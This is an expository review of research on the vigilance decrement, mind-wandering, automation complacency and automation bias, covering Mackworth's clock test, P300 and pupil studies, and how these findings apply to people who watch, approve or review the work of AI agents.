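# Mind-wandering, automation complacency and the human supervision of AI systems

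## What supervisors of automation do, and how their attention is measured

People who supervise automation watch, approve or review what an automated system does, and can intervene when something goes wrong. Pilots supervise the autopilot, and control-room operators supervise the automation in chemical plants. More and more people now supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing software or booking travel, without instruction at each step.

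Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. People who do it notice less as a watch goes on, and researchers still disagree about why. Some think that supervisors' minds wander. Others think that supervisors stop checking a system that has always worked, or that watching closely takes effort that people cannot or will not sustain.

### The radar watch and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, with radar observers watching their screens for the small blips that indicated a submarine. The observers had long training and an obvious motive to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch, as the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. In 1943, the Royal Air Force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*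 (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

Mackworth built the Clock Test, a laboratory imitation of the radar watch. As Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one equal step each second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour. On either count, no more than one movement in a hundred was a signal. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

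*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the break afterwards did as well as they had at the start. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged the participant to try harder, and performance rose sharply. It is not clear that the encouragement caused the improvement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) attributes it to the interruption and notes that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In either case, performance improved without a rest, which is hard to explain if the participants were simply worn out.

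Researchers call this pattern the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare events as time on task (time spent working without a break) increases. The size of the decrement is less settled than its existence. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal stayed still, like a spot of light, the loss was small and came quickly, reaching its full size by about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when the eyes had to follow something, as with Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue. Teichner also complained that few of the studies had properly measured how well participants could detect the signal before the watch began, which makes it hard to say how much their performance declined.

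A falling detection rate can also have several causes. The watcher may have lost sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from normal operation, or may have adopted a stricter criterion, wanting more evidence before reporting anything. Klein and Feltmate add that the watcher may have stopped attending, by looking away, dozing or daydreaming. Someone who stops attending for five minutes reports neither real signals nor false ones, so their scores are hard to distinguish from those of someone who has become both more cautious and less sensitive. To separate these cases, researchers need some evidence of where the watcher's attention was.

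### Mind-wandering and the thought probe

Mind-wandering is a shift of attention from the task to thoughts that the task did not prompt, as when an operator plans dinner while the gauges are steady. Researchers differ on whether these thoughts can be related to the task. *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)* counts only unrelated thoughts, while *A Neurophysiological and Neuropsychological Consideration of Mindful Movement* also allows for task-related ones. For example, an operator might be thinking about last week's pump failure, which concerns the plant but not what the gauges show now. The distinction matters for supervision because a pilot who is mentally rehearsing the landing is doing part of the job and can still miss a warning light.

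Mind-wandering can also be deliberate. A supervisor may decide that a quiet stretch is a good time to think about something else, or may drift off without meaning to and notice only later. People differ in how soon they notice.

Researchers usually measure mind-wandering by self-report. In the thought-probe method, the experimenter interrupts the task at unpredictable moments and asks what the person was thinking just before the interruption. The person picks from a list, gives a rating or describes the thought freely. The mind-wandering rate is the share of probes at which people report being off task.

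Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, collect decent evidence that people's reports of mind-wandering are informative. People report more off-task thought in easy tasks than in hard ones, and more late in a task than early. Just before they report being off task, they make more errors and their reaction times vary more. The reports also vary with pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, which people can hardly adjust to match how they see themselves.

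The absolute rates deserve less confidence. Nazari, Fitzgerald and Kazemi (2025), in *The Relative Accuracy of Different Methods for Measuring Mind Wandering Subtypes*, repeat an estimate from Killingsworth and Gilbert's smartphone survey that minds wander for about half of waking life. Kane and colleagues suspect that the survey's design inflated it, because phones buzz for many reasons, so people may not have noted their thoughts when the signal came, and because they reported their mood before their thoughts. Rates of 25 to 35 percent are more typical.

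Probes have other weaknesses. In two of the three studies that Kane and colleagues cite on probe frequency, people reported less mind-wandering when they were probed more often. Asking people whether their mind-wandering was deliberate is more likely to produce a wrong answer than asking whether it happened, because they must explain how a thought began, and people are often wrong about the causes of their own thoughts.

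Probes pose a further problem in research on supervision because they interrupt a watch that is otherwise uneventful. If a telephone call could revive Mackworth's watchers, a probe every few minutes may revive a supervisor. Each probe also samples a single moment, so it cannot show that an off-task thought caused a miss minutes earlier or later. A supervisor who honestly reports being on task may still have been looking at the wrong gauge.

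### The Sustained Attention to Response Task

Researchers often place their probes inside a laboratory exercise called the Sustained Attention to Response Task, or SART. Participants see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, researchers measure how often participants press for the forbidden digit, how often they fail to press for the others, and the speed and variability of their responses.

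The SART is convenient because it produces many errors in a short time, but it differs greatly from watching a machine that rarely fails. Participants respond constantly and typically err by responding when they should not, whereas the supervisor of a reliable system may do nothing for hours and typically errs by failing to intervene. The forbidden digit also has to appear often enough for researchers to count the mistakes, while *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes systems that fail once in ten million hours of use.

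SART participants also tend to know when they have slipped, which biases their answers to the probes. Kane and colleagues describe an experiment by Schubert and colleagues in which people reported more mind-wandering after wrongly pressing the key than after correctly holding back. Some of them may have inferred from the error that their minds had wandered. A supervisor who misses a fault usually gets no such cue. The SART also contains no automation for participants to trust. Its results are therefore relevant to whether attention lapses in dull, repetitive work, but are weak evidence about how often a person will choose to check a machine.

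### Out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation in industrial process plants leaves the human operator with two jobs: to monitor whether the automatic system is working, and to take over, or call someone who can, when it is not. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines both jobs.

Bainbridge's conclusion that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible is stronger than the data support. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. But Mackworth's watchers got worse and still caught signals, and Teichner found only a small loss for stationary signals. Bainbridge had other reasons for pessimism. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without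 noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

Even a vigilant operator may have trouble taking over from an automatic system. Manual skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner just when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from an automatic system immediately doesn't have time to do this.

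The out-of-the-loop problem is that, after a period of passive monitoring, supervisors have difficulty understanding a failure and taking over. Endsley and Kiris found experimental evidence for it in 1995. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions, and then had the system fail. People who had been relying on it were slower to decide for themselves and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The results depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was running. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving the answer. Gouraud and colleagues take a three-level definition from them, in which a person is out of the loop when they have stopped perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, or being able to predict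 what comes next.

The term describes a condition without specifying its cause. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, use it to cover lost awareness, over-reliance and declining vigilance. Gouraud and colleagues cite an accident that shows how broad the term is. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were absorbed by a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. It crashed in clear weather. The pilots were thinking about the aircraft, so their minds had not wandered under the narrower definition.

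### Watching, approving and reviewing AI systems

People who supervise AI systems do at least three different things, and the older research fits them unequally.

Some supervisors watch a continuous process. A driver monitors a car that steers itself, or an office worker follows an AI agent live as it clicks through a website. A failure can happen at any moment, no alert signals it, and the evidence may leave the screen within seconds. This kind of supervision resembles a classic vigilance task. The signals are rare, brief and irregularly timed, all of which *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists among the conditions that make signals harder to catch.

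Other supervisors approve single actions. The agent stops and sends an approval request, which asks a person to allow one step, such as deleting a file or making a payment. The supervisor does not have to guess when to look, and the request stays on the screen until someone answers it, which removes much of what made Mackworth's clock hard. But if harmful requests are rare, the right answer is still nearly always yes. In this respect approving is closer to the SART than to the clock, because the supervisor presses a button out of habit and occasionally needs to hold back. The likeness is limited, because a request may take several minutes to read, while a SART digit takes a glance. A faster pace of requests could make the two tasks more alike. In the vigilance experiments, detection got worse when more events per minute needed inspection, even when the proportion of true signals stayed the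 same. But those experiments used rates of about 5 to 30 events a minute, which is faster than anyone could read most requests.

Reviewing finished work resembles the radar watch even less. The reviewer has a complete piece of code or a report, sets the pace, and can reread a doubtful passage, because any error stays where it is. Time on task may still matter, since, as Shalev remarks, a spelling mistake is easy to spot in one sentence and harder in a long text. But even a fully attentive reviewer can miss an error if they don't know enough to recognise it. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept.

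The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's findings to people who check the output of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and agents. Her point about fading skill applies well, since people who stop writing code or reports may become worse at judging them. It is less clear that the half-hour limit applies, because a reviewer reading a document is not waiting for something to happen. Many jobs mix all three kinds of supervision. A programmer may watch an agent for a while, approve some of its commands and read the resulting code at the end of the day.

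When such a supervisor lets a failure through, the record usually contains the failure and either no response or a click on "approve". At least three explanations could fit that record. The supervisor's mind may have wandered, in which case, according to the decoupling hypothesis, they took in little even of what was in plain view. Automation complacency may have led them to expect the system to work and check it less than its real failure rate warranted. Or they may have begun the watch checking carefully but become unable or unwilling to keep up the effort.

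## The view that supervisors' attention turns inward

According to the decoupling hypothesis, which the psychologists Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler proposed in 2006, a supervisor whose mind has wandered takes in less because their attention has shifted from their surroundings to their own thoughts. A plant operator working out how to pay for a new roof could then miss a rising pressure reading while looking straight at it.

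Smallwood and Schooler worked mostly with people who were reading or doing simple key-pressing tasks. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues extended the idea to pilots, drivers and other people who supervise automation.

### Why inward thought would weaken perception

Schooler, Smallwood and colleagues (2011), in *Meta-awareness, perceptual decoupling and the wandering mind*, argue that decoupling may be useful. To plan for goals beyond the task in front of them, people need to hold a thought steady for a while, and a busy display would keep interrupting it. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* gives the same explanation, that decoupling keeps the train of thought going by shutting out what is happening nearby.

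Kam and Handy (2013), in *The neurocognitive consequences of the wandering mind*, describe a possible reason that mind-wandering weakens perception. Picturing a beach activates much of the same visual cortex as seeing one, so a vivid daydream may occupy regions that would otherwise process the gauges. They say this explanation is still uncertain.

According to the decoupling hypothesis, thinking about something other than the task causes the loss of perception. The hypothesis doesn't explain what a night-shift operator misses when half asleep and thinking of nothing in particular. Weak perception late in a watch therefore supports the hypothesis only if there is some sign that the person was thinking about something else.

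A rival account, the executive-failure hypothesis, holds that minds wander because people fail to keep their attention on the task. Kam and Handy explain how to tell the two accounts apart by measuring responses to things unrelated to the task, such as a noise in the corridor. If control over attention has merely lapsed, the brain should respond to the noise at least as strongly as before. If attention has turned inward, the brain should respond less to everything. The accounts can be combined, since a lapse of control could let a daydream start, and the daydream could then weaken perception.

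Brain scans give some support to the idea that a wandering mind is busy. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Christoff and colleagues, who scanned people during the SART. Before participants reported being off task, the scans showed more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when people have no external task. They also showed activity in regions normally used to control attention. One would expect this if daydreams compete with the task for the same resources.

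Gouraud and colleagues apply this to supervision through working memory, the limited amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once. Off-task thoughts fill it up, which leaves less room for keeping track of the system. They do not set their argument out in steps, but it depends on five claims:

1. Monitoring a reliable system demands little, so supervisors' minds wander more.
2. While their minds wander, supervisors perceive less of the display.
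3. They store less of it in memory.
4. Their picture of what the system is doing goes out of date.
5. When the system fails, they intervene late or not at all.

Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between mind-wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem is still unclear. Most of the evidence concerns perception, and most of it comes from laboratory tasks without automation.

### Whether monitoring makes minds wander

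People's minds wander more during easy tasks, which fits the first claim. Schooler and colleagues report that they also wander more during tasks that leave gaps between the moments that need attention. Gouraud and colleagues report the same for monotonous tasks and familiar material, and mention pilots in a flight simulator who thought more about unrelated matters when the automation left them nothing to do.

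The claim that monitoring demands little of operators is less certain. Gouraud and colleagues themselves cite work by Warm and colleagues, who found that monitoring is stressful and mentally demanding. Both descriptions could be true, because an operator in a quiet control room has little to do but still needs effort to keep watching. If so, it matters whether operators' minds wander because they have spare capacity or because the effort has become too much. These are different causes, even if the operators report the same daydream.

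More mind-wandering also doesn't necessarily lead to more missed faults. An operator who checks every gauge once a minute and daydreams only between checks may miss no more faults than one who doesn't daydream. Daydreaming becomes dangerous if it delays the next check or weakens the operator's perception during it.

### Weaker responses in the brain

Much of the evidence that mind-wandering weakens perception comes from electrodes that record voltage at the scalp. When someone sees a digit, this voltage rises and falls in a characteristic way over about the next half-second. Researchers average the recordings over many digits to separate this response from background activity. The response includes a positive peak, called the P300 or P3, roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds after the digit appears. Researchers treat the size of this peak as a measure of how much attention the person gave to the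 digit.

In *Going AWOL in the Brain* (2008), Smallwood, Beach and colleagues recorded the P300 in 22 people during a 40-minute version of the SART. A character appeared about every two seconds. Participants were told to press a button for any digit but not for the letter X, which appeared once or twice in each block of 30 to 90 seconds. After each block, the experimenters asked whether participants had been on task, "tuned out" (off task and aware of it) or "zoned out" (off task without having noticed). Participants wrongly pressed the button for 32 percent of the Xs and reported being off task 54 percent of the times they were asked.

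The researchers then looked at brain responses to the six digits before each probe. At an electrode towards the back of the head, the P300 averaged 7.1 microvolts when participants went on to report being on task. It was about a quarter smaller when they reported tuning out (5.1 microvolts) or zoning out (5.4 microvolts). It was also smaller before participants wrongly pressed for an X than before they correctly held back (6.0 against 7.4 microvolts).

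Kam and Handy stress that the loss can be partial, so someone whose P300 is three-quarters of its usual size may still have seen the digit. The statistical evidence is also weaker for zoning out, which is the most worrying case because supervisors who have zoned out do not know that they should look again. Tuning out differed significantly from being on task (p = .02), but the difference for zoning out fell just short of significance (p = .07).

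Sleepiness might produce the same result. Smallwood and colleagues argued that it had not, because low arousal should also have weakened the brain's responses to the digits in the first 200 milliseconds, and they found no such change. In a later experiment that Kam and Handy review, Kam and colleagues added irrelevant tones and peripheral images to a version of the SART and told participants to report their attention as usual. Early responses to both the tones and the images were weaker before off-task reports. This suggests that mind-wandering reduces perception quite generally, as the decoupling hypothesis predicts. But if mind-wandering does weaken early responses, the lack of weakening in the earlier experiment is a shaky reason to rule out sleepiness.

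Barron and colleagues tested the hypothesis against executive failure more directly. Their participants watched for a rare target and ignored equally rare distractors. Kam and Handy report that participants who afterwards said they had thought more about other things had smaller P3s to both targets and distractors. If these participants had merely lost control of their attention, they should have responded to the distractors at least as strongly as everyone else. However, Barron and colleagues compared different people rather than the same people at different moments, and those who daydreamed more may also have been more tired or less interested.

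The effect also occurs with distressing material. Kam and colleagues showed participants photographs of hands in painful and neutral situations, and found that P3s to the painful ones were smaller just before participants reported being off task. In a second experiment, participants rated the painful photographs as less painful when their minds had wandered. So alarming content does not always pull attention back, at least when it is a photograph in a laboratory and nothing depends on it.

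### Alpha waves and sleepiness

Alpha waves, a brain rhythm of about 8 to 14 cycles per second, are another possible sign of decoupling. They tend to be stronger in brain regions that are suppressing sensory information, so stronger alpha waves over the visual cortex suggest that someone is shutting out what they see. According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, stronger alpha is the most common finding in scalp-electrode studies of mind-wandering.

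One frequently cited result supports this view less directly than it seems to. In 2017, Gouraud and colleagues cited O'Connell and colleagues for the finding that alpha activity over the visual cortex rises during mind-wandering. O'Connell and colleagues asked participants to spot images that stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest, and treated a missed image as a lapse of attention. Gouraud and his co-authors noted in a later paper that the participants were not asked about their thoughts. The results therefore show that the brain behaves differently before a miss, but cannot show that the participants were daydreaming.

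Other researchers disagree about whether alpha rises or falls. Braboszcz and Delorme, who found a different pattern, interpreted the brain activity in their study as a sign of low alertness. Wienke, Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-wandering Is Accompanied by Both Local Sleep and Enhanced Processes*, recorded brain activity while people searched a display for an item that stood out. During mind-wandering, they found sleep-like activity but also stronger signs that the brain was directing attention to places on the display. The stronger signs of attention are hard to reconcile with any simple claim that a wandering mind shuts out the screen. The sleep-like activity raises the possibility that drowsiness both sets off mind-wandering and weakens perception, in which case mind-wandering would be a symptom of drowsiness rather than the cause of the weaker perception.

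The timing of mind-wandering gives some evidence for the original theory. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites a working-memory experiment in which mind-wandering came before poor performance rather than after it. The theory requires that order, although drowsiness could precede both.

People who supervise automation show only part of the laboratory pattern. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021) studied people supervising a simulated drone. When participants' minds had wandered to unrelated matters, the study found a weaker early response to beeps and slightly stronger alpha, but no drop in the P3.

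### Whether people infer daydreams from their mistakes

Most of these experiments rely on thought probes, which people answer after the event. Head and Helton, in *The troubling science of neurophenomenology* (2018), argue that this makes the evidence misleading. They showed participants a word just before a trial that tested their performance. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed the word, tried to recognise it, and reported whether they had been on or off task. Participants were just as aware of the word when they said they had been off task as when they said they had been on task. Head and Helton suggest that people may report mind-wandering to explain how they have just performed.

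This is a serious problem for the P300 experiment. Smallwood and colleagues found smaller P300s before both wrong button presses and off-task reports, and took this as evidence that the two reflect the same mental state. But if participants inferred from a wrong press that their minds had wandered, as Schubert and colleagues' participants may have done, their off-task reports would follow periods with small P300s regardless of what they had been thinking about.

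Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, showed that people do infer that their minds have wandered from signs that they are performing badly. Participants pressed a key in time with a square that appeared at a steady rhythm. In the first experiment, with 40 people, a coloured dot told them every five trials whether they were doing well, but its colour was random. The odds that a participant would report mind-wandering were about 46 percent higher after a red dot than after a green one. The negative feedback might itself have distracted people, so in a second experiment, with 111 people, the researchers secretly delayed the square by 350 milliseconds after some key presses to make participants think they had pressed too early. The delay raised the odds of reporting mind-wandering by about 22 percent.

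In both experiments, participants' timing was also more erratic before they said that their minds had wandered, even after the researchers had allowed for the false feedback. People seem to base their reports on both what they remember of their thoughts and clues about how well they have done. The reports contain real information, but they probably make the link between mind-wandering and error look stronger than it is.

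Kane and colleagues point out that even Nisbett and Wilson, whom sceptics of introspection cite, trusted people's reports of what they were thinking much more than their reports of why. This reasonably defends asking people what was on their minds. It is a weaker answer to the experiments by Polychroni and colleagues, who asked participants only whether their minds had wandered and still changed their answers with a coloured dot.

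Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, reply to Head and Helton with evidence from an experiment in which people supervised a simulated aircraft. They scheduled their probes independently of what happened in the task. They also let participants report thoughts about the task, such as worries about their own performance, separately from unrelated thoughts. When they analysed pupil size, they discarded any ten-second stretch in which a participant had clicked a button. Pupil size still differed depending on whether participants had been on or off task.

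These precautions make it much less likely that participants were reacting to a mistake, but they don't rule it out. Failing to click can also be a mistake, and discarding the stretches with clicks doesn't remove those cases.

Gouraud and colleagues also argue that people do not base their reports of mind-wandering on their own poor performance. In driving and tracking tasks, people perform worse before they report mind-wandering, and they would have corrected this if they had noticed it. But a driver might notice only when the probe arrives that the car has drifted, and infer from this that they were daydreaming. Gouraud and colleagues have stronger evidence in studies where people filled in a questionnaire about their mind-wandering before the task began, because mistakes in the task could not have influenced their answers.

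None of this explains Head and Helton's main finding. If mind-wandering weakens perception, people should have been less aware of the word when they reported being off task, but they were not. Gouraud and colleagues did not test what their participants had perceived. The results may be compatible if a single word on a nearly empty screen is so easy to see that even a weakened response is enough to notice it. If so, the laboratory effect may matter for faint or cluttered signals but hardly at all for a large red warning.

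### Pupils that shrink and pupils that widen

In the simulated aircraft experiment, participants' pupils averaged 3.93 millimetres when they were on task and 3.75 when they were thinking about something unrelated. Gouraud and colleagues take the smaller pupils as evidence of decoupling.

Other studies found the opposite. The review that the same three researchers published a year earlier describes pupils widening when people's minds wander, and their 2018 paper mentions two studies that found larger pupils during unrelated thought. If pupils can either widen or narrow when the mind wanders, it is hard to see how pupil size could be evidence for anything.

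Researchers disagree partly because they measure two different things, the pupil's baseline width and how much it widens in response to an event, such as a digit on the screen. Gouraud and colleagues cite a 2011 pupil study by Smallwood and colleagues for a larger baseline, while Schooler and colleagues cite the same study for smaller responses to events. The same person can show both, and the smaller response is the more direct sign that the event made less of an impression.

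Gouraud and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference in baseline, based on two studies, by Unsworth and Robison and by Konishi and colleagues, in which people did best when their pupils were of medium size. Small pupils were associated with poor performance and inward thought. Large pupils were also associated with poor performance, but people with large pupils tended to be distracted by something outside the task, such as a noise or an itch. If some earlier studies counted distracted people as mind-wanderers, they would have found larger pupils.

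This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to go back to the studies that found larger pupils and check how many off-task reports were about outside distractions.

Small pupils are also ambiguous, because pupils shrink when people become drowsy. A pupil 3.75 millimetres in diameter has an area about 9 percent smaller than one of 3.93 millimetres, which would make little difference to whether an operator can read a gauge. At most, smaller pupils show that the operator's state has changed, and other evidence is needed to show that the operator is daydreaming.

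### What people remember afterwards

If people perceive less while their minds wander, they should also remember less. Schooler and colleagues report that people who are generally prone to off-task thought do remember less, and that any given person remembers less from the moments when their mind has wandered.

The best evidence comes from studies of reading, in which people who report more mind-wandering understand less of the text. Schooler and colleagues attribute this to the reader's model of the situation, which tracks who is where and what has happened so far. Readers whose minds wander build a model with too little detail to support inferences, so they can follow a sentence without grasping what it implies about the plot.

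Eye movements suggest how this happens. In one experiment, participants read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* while a camera tracked their eyes. How long readers look at a word normally depends on features such as how common it is. During mind-wandering, their eyes kept moving across the page, but these features had less effect on how long they looked at each word. A supervisor's eyes might likewise keep moving from gauge to gauge after they have stopped taking in the readings, so a record of where someone looked is poor evidence of what they noticed.

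*Examining the effect of expected test format and test difficulty* reports that how much mind-wandering impaired memory depended on the format and difficulty of the test, and suggests that different tests require different amounts of detail. Head and Helton's participants, who had to recognise a word they had just seen, showed no impairment. This matters for supervision because an operator may only have to recognise that a screen looks wrong, or may have to recall what the pressure was ten minutes ago, and a laboratory result for one kind of memory may not apply to the other.

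It would be more useful to know what supervisors remember of their own displays. The closest test in Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review is Willems and Truitt's study of air traffic controllers. When the controllers monitored traffic passively, they were slower to answer questions about it, and they recalled less as the traffic increased.

This is weak support for the decoupling hypothesis. Gouraud and colleagues mention no measure of what the controllers were thinking about. The controllers also recalled less when there was more traffic, whereas undemanding work is supposed to make minds wander. They may simply have had more aircraft to remember.

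Researchers could test this better with an existing method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Gouraud and colleagues describe. An experimenter stops a flight simulation, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the current situation. The experimenter could first ask where the pilot's attention had been. If the hypothesis is right, pilots whose minds had wandered should know less about what the displays had just shown than pilots who had been watching them.

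The supervision experiments at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where Gouraud worked, did not include such a test. Gouraud (2018), in *Mind wandering dynamic in automated environments and its influence on out-of-the-loop situations*, summarises the signs of decoupling found in participants' ratings of how demanding the task was, in their pupils and blinks, and in their brain activity. These signs indicate that people were less engaged, but do not by themselves show that they remembered less.

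### From an outdated picture to a late intervention

Gouraud and colleagues use a model by Smallwood to explain how a brief lapse could grow into a serious one. Someone whose mind wanders takes in less, so their understanding of the situation gets worse. A display they only half understand then holds their attention less well, so their mind wanders more. For example, an operator who misses that a backup pump has started may find the next few readings puzzling, stop trying to make sense of them and become even less attentive.

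The evidence for this spiral comes mainly from research on reading. A reader who has missed a chapter cannot recover it from the current page, but an operator who has missed ten minutes can often see the system's current state from the gauges. An outdated picture of the system should therefore do most harm when the operator needs information that the current display does not show, such as how a reading has changed, which mode the automation is in, or what it has already done.

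Accidents show that people can badly misunderstand a system, but rarely show why. Gouraud and colleagues cite the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots had selected the wrong units for their descent and the aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The units appeared on the selection button and not on the display. Perhaps the pilots failed to make a routine check, as Gouraud and colleagues suggest, but pilots paying close attention could have made the same mistake with that design.

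A supervisor whose mind has wandered must also return to the task in time to intervene. People often fail to notice that their minds have wandered. In a reading experiment that Schooler and colleagues describe, participants caught themselves mind-wandering about four times in 45 minutes, yet they were still off task at about 15 percent of the probes. Schooler and colleagues raise the possibility that even when people do catch themselves, something external, such as a sound, has already ended the daydream. An alarm could end a supervisor's daydream in this way, but a fault that sets off no alarm could continue for as long as the daydream does.

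Evidence on how people act while their minds wander is mixed. According to Kam and Handy, people followed a moving target less accurately when they were off task, and a cue that normally sped up their responses no longer helped. But reaction times do not become consistently slower, and in the SART, people whose minds have wandered often respond too fast. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* reports that results for measures such as how steadily people hold their speed varied with how researchers detected mind-wandering. Gouraud and colleagues found in 2021 that people supervising the simulated drone answered the beeps as quickly when their minds had wandered as when they were on task.

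One explanation is that daydreams vary in depth. Most people can drive while thinking about something else, so a shallow daydream may leave people perceptive enough to make simple responses, while a deep one may prevent even those. Smallwood found some evidence for this by planting errors in a text, from made-up words to statements that contradicted the story. When readers' minds wandered, the change in their eye movements depended on the kind of error. Differences in depth would explain why a supervisor whose mind is wandering still answers a beep but misses a subtle fault. They would also make the hypothesis hard to refute, because researchers could call any harmless daydream shallow unless they measured its depth before seeing whether the supervisor caught the fault.

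## The view that supervisors check less because they trust the system

A supervisor can miss a fault without daydreaming. An operator who has seen a pump controller work correctly for three years may check it less often because they no longer expect to find anything wrong. They may spend the morning concentrating on overdue maintenance requests and be reading one when the controller fails.

To show automation complacency, researchers would have to establish that the operator checked the controller less, that they did so because they expected it to work, and that it failed often enough that they should have checked more. Most studies establish only some of these points.

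According to the complacency view, supervisors check a reliable system less because checking seems like wasted effort. They nearly always find nothing when they check, and nothing goes wrong when they skip a check. Neither experience warns them of the failure to come. They need not be lazy or badly trained to check less, since they are drawing a fairly sensible conclusion from what they have seen.

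If supervisors check less because they trust the system, misses should depend on how the system has behaved and on what other work the supervisor has to do. Under the decoupling hypothesis, they should depend instead on what the supervisor was thinking about. The complacency explanation also requires no disputed claims about perception, because people cannot see a reading they never look at.

### The 1993 reliability experiment

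*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants had to keep a moving target centred, manage the aircraft's fuel, and supervise an automated routine that checked the engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. When the routine missed a malfunction, they were supposed to notice and deal with it themselves.

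The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed at 87.5 percent for some participants and at about 56 percent for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

Participants caught about four in five of the routine's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants supervised only the gauges and caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the reliability changed.

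The second experiment shows that the failures were easy enough to see. It is also evidence against mind-wandering as the explanation for the missed failures in the first. People who only had to supervise the gauges had the most opportunity to daydream, yet they did best. Those who missed failures were busy with two other tasks, which probably had their attention.

However, neither experiment was much like supervising a highly reliable system. Even at 87.5 percent reliability, the routine missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes, so participants who only had to watch the gauges still regularly had malfunctions to deal with. The sessions also ended around the time Mackworth's watchers had begun to miss more signals. Someone who waits months for a failure might daydream much more.

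It is also unclear whether trust explains the result. Parasuraman and colleagues found a difference between automation with steady reliability and automation with changing reliability, but steady automation can still be poor. People have little reason to trust a routine that misses nearly half of all malfunctions. Perhaps participants whose automation stayed the same settled into a habit, while each drop in reliability prompted the others to look again.

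### Complacency and automation bias

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought this work together with research on automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor a process, and automation bias in people who use a decision aid, such as a program that suggests a diagnosis.

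A programmer who supervises an AI agent could show both complacency and automation bias. If the last fifty test logs were fine and the programmer doesn't open the next one, that may be complacency. If the agent reports that a bug is in the login code and the programmer accepts this without looking for other causes, that is automation bias.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people fail to act because the automation did not alert them, as when the agent's report leaves out a security hole and the programmer never looks for one. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice from the automation. The programmer might delete a file on the agent's recommendation even though another program visibly depends on it.

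Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Their model works roughly as follows:

1. Some people are readier than others to rely on automation, and a reliable, consistent system makes anyone readier. Parasuraman and Manzey call this readiness "complacency potential".
2. In a particular situation, especially one with competing tasks, this readiness leads people to look at less of the evidence or to process it less carefully.
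3. If the automation is right, they suffer no harm, and their readiness to rely on it grows.
4. If the automation is wrong, they may make an error. If they then discover the error, they become more careful.

The second step explains why the participants who had only the gauges to watch did so well. They may have trusted the routine as much as the others did, but no other task competed for their attention.

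The last two steps imply that failures nobody discovers will increase a supervisor's confidence when they should reduce it. For example, a programmer who approves faulty code and never hears about the fault will remember the approval as one more success.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both experts and beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it. They also find that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their conclusion about training may be too pessimistic. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some participants to rare automation failures during training, and these participants later checked the automation's advice more thoroughly. The exposure did not rule out errors, but the result fits the model, in which people become more careful after they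 have seen a failure. Telling people that failures happen may have much less effect.

The model is hard to test as a whole because almost any missed failure would fit it. It includes the person, the situation and the system, and allows for people who look too little as well as people who look without taking much in. To test the claim about trust, researchers have to measure how often people check and compare that with how often they should.

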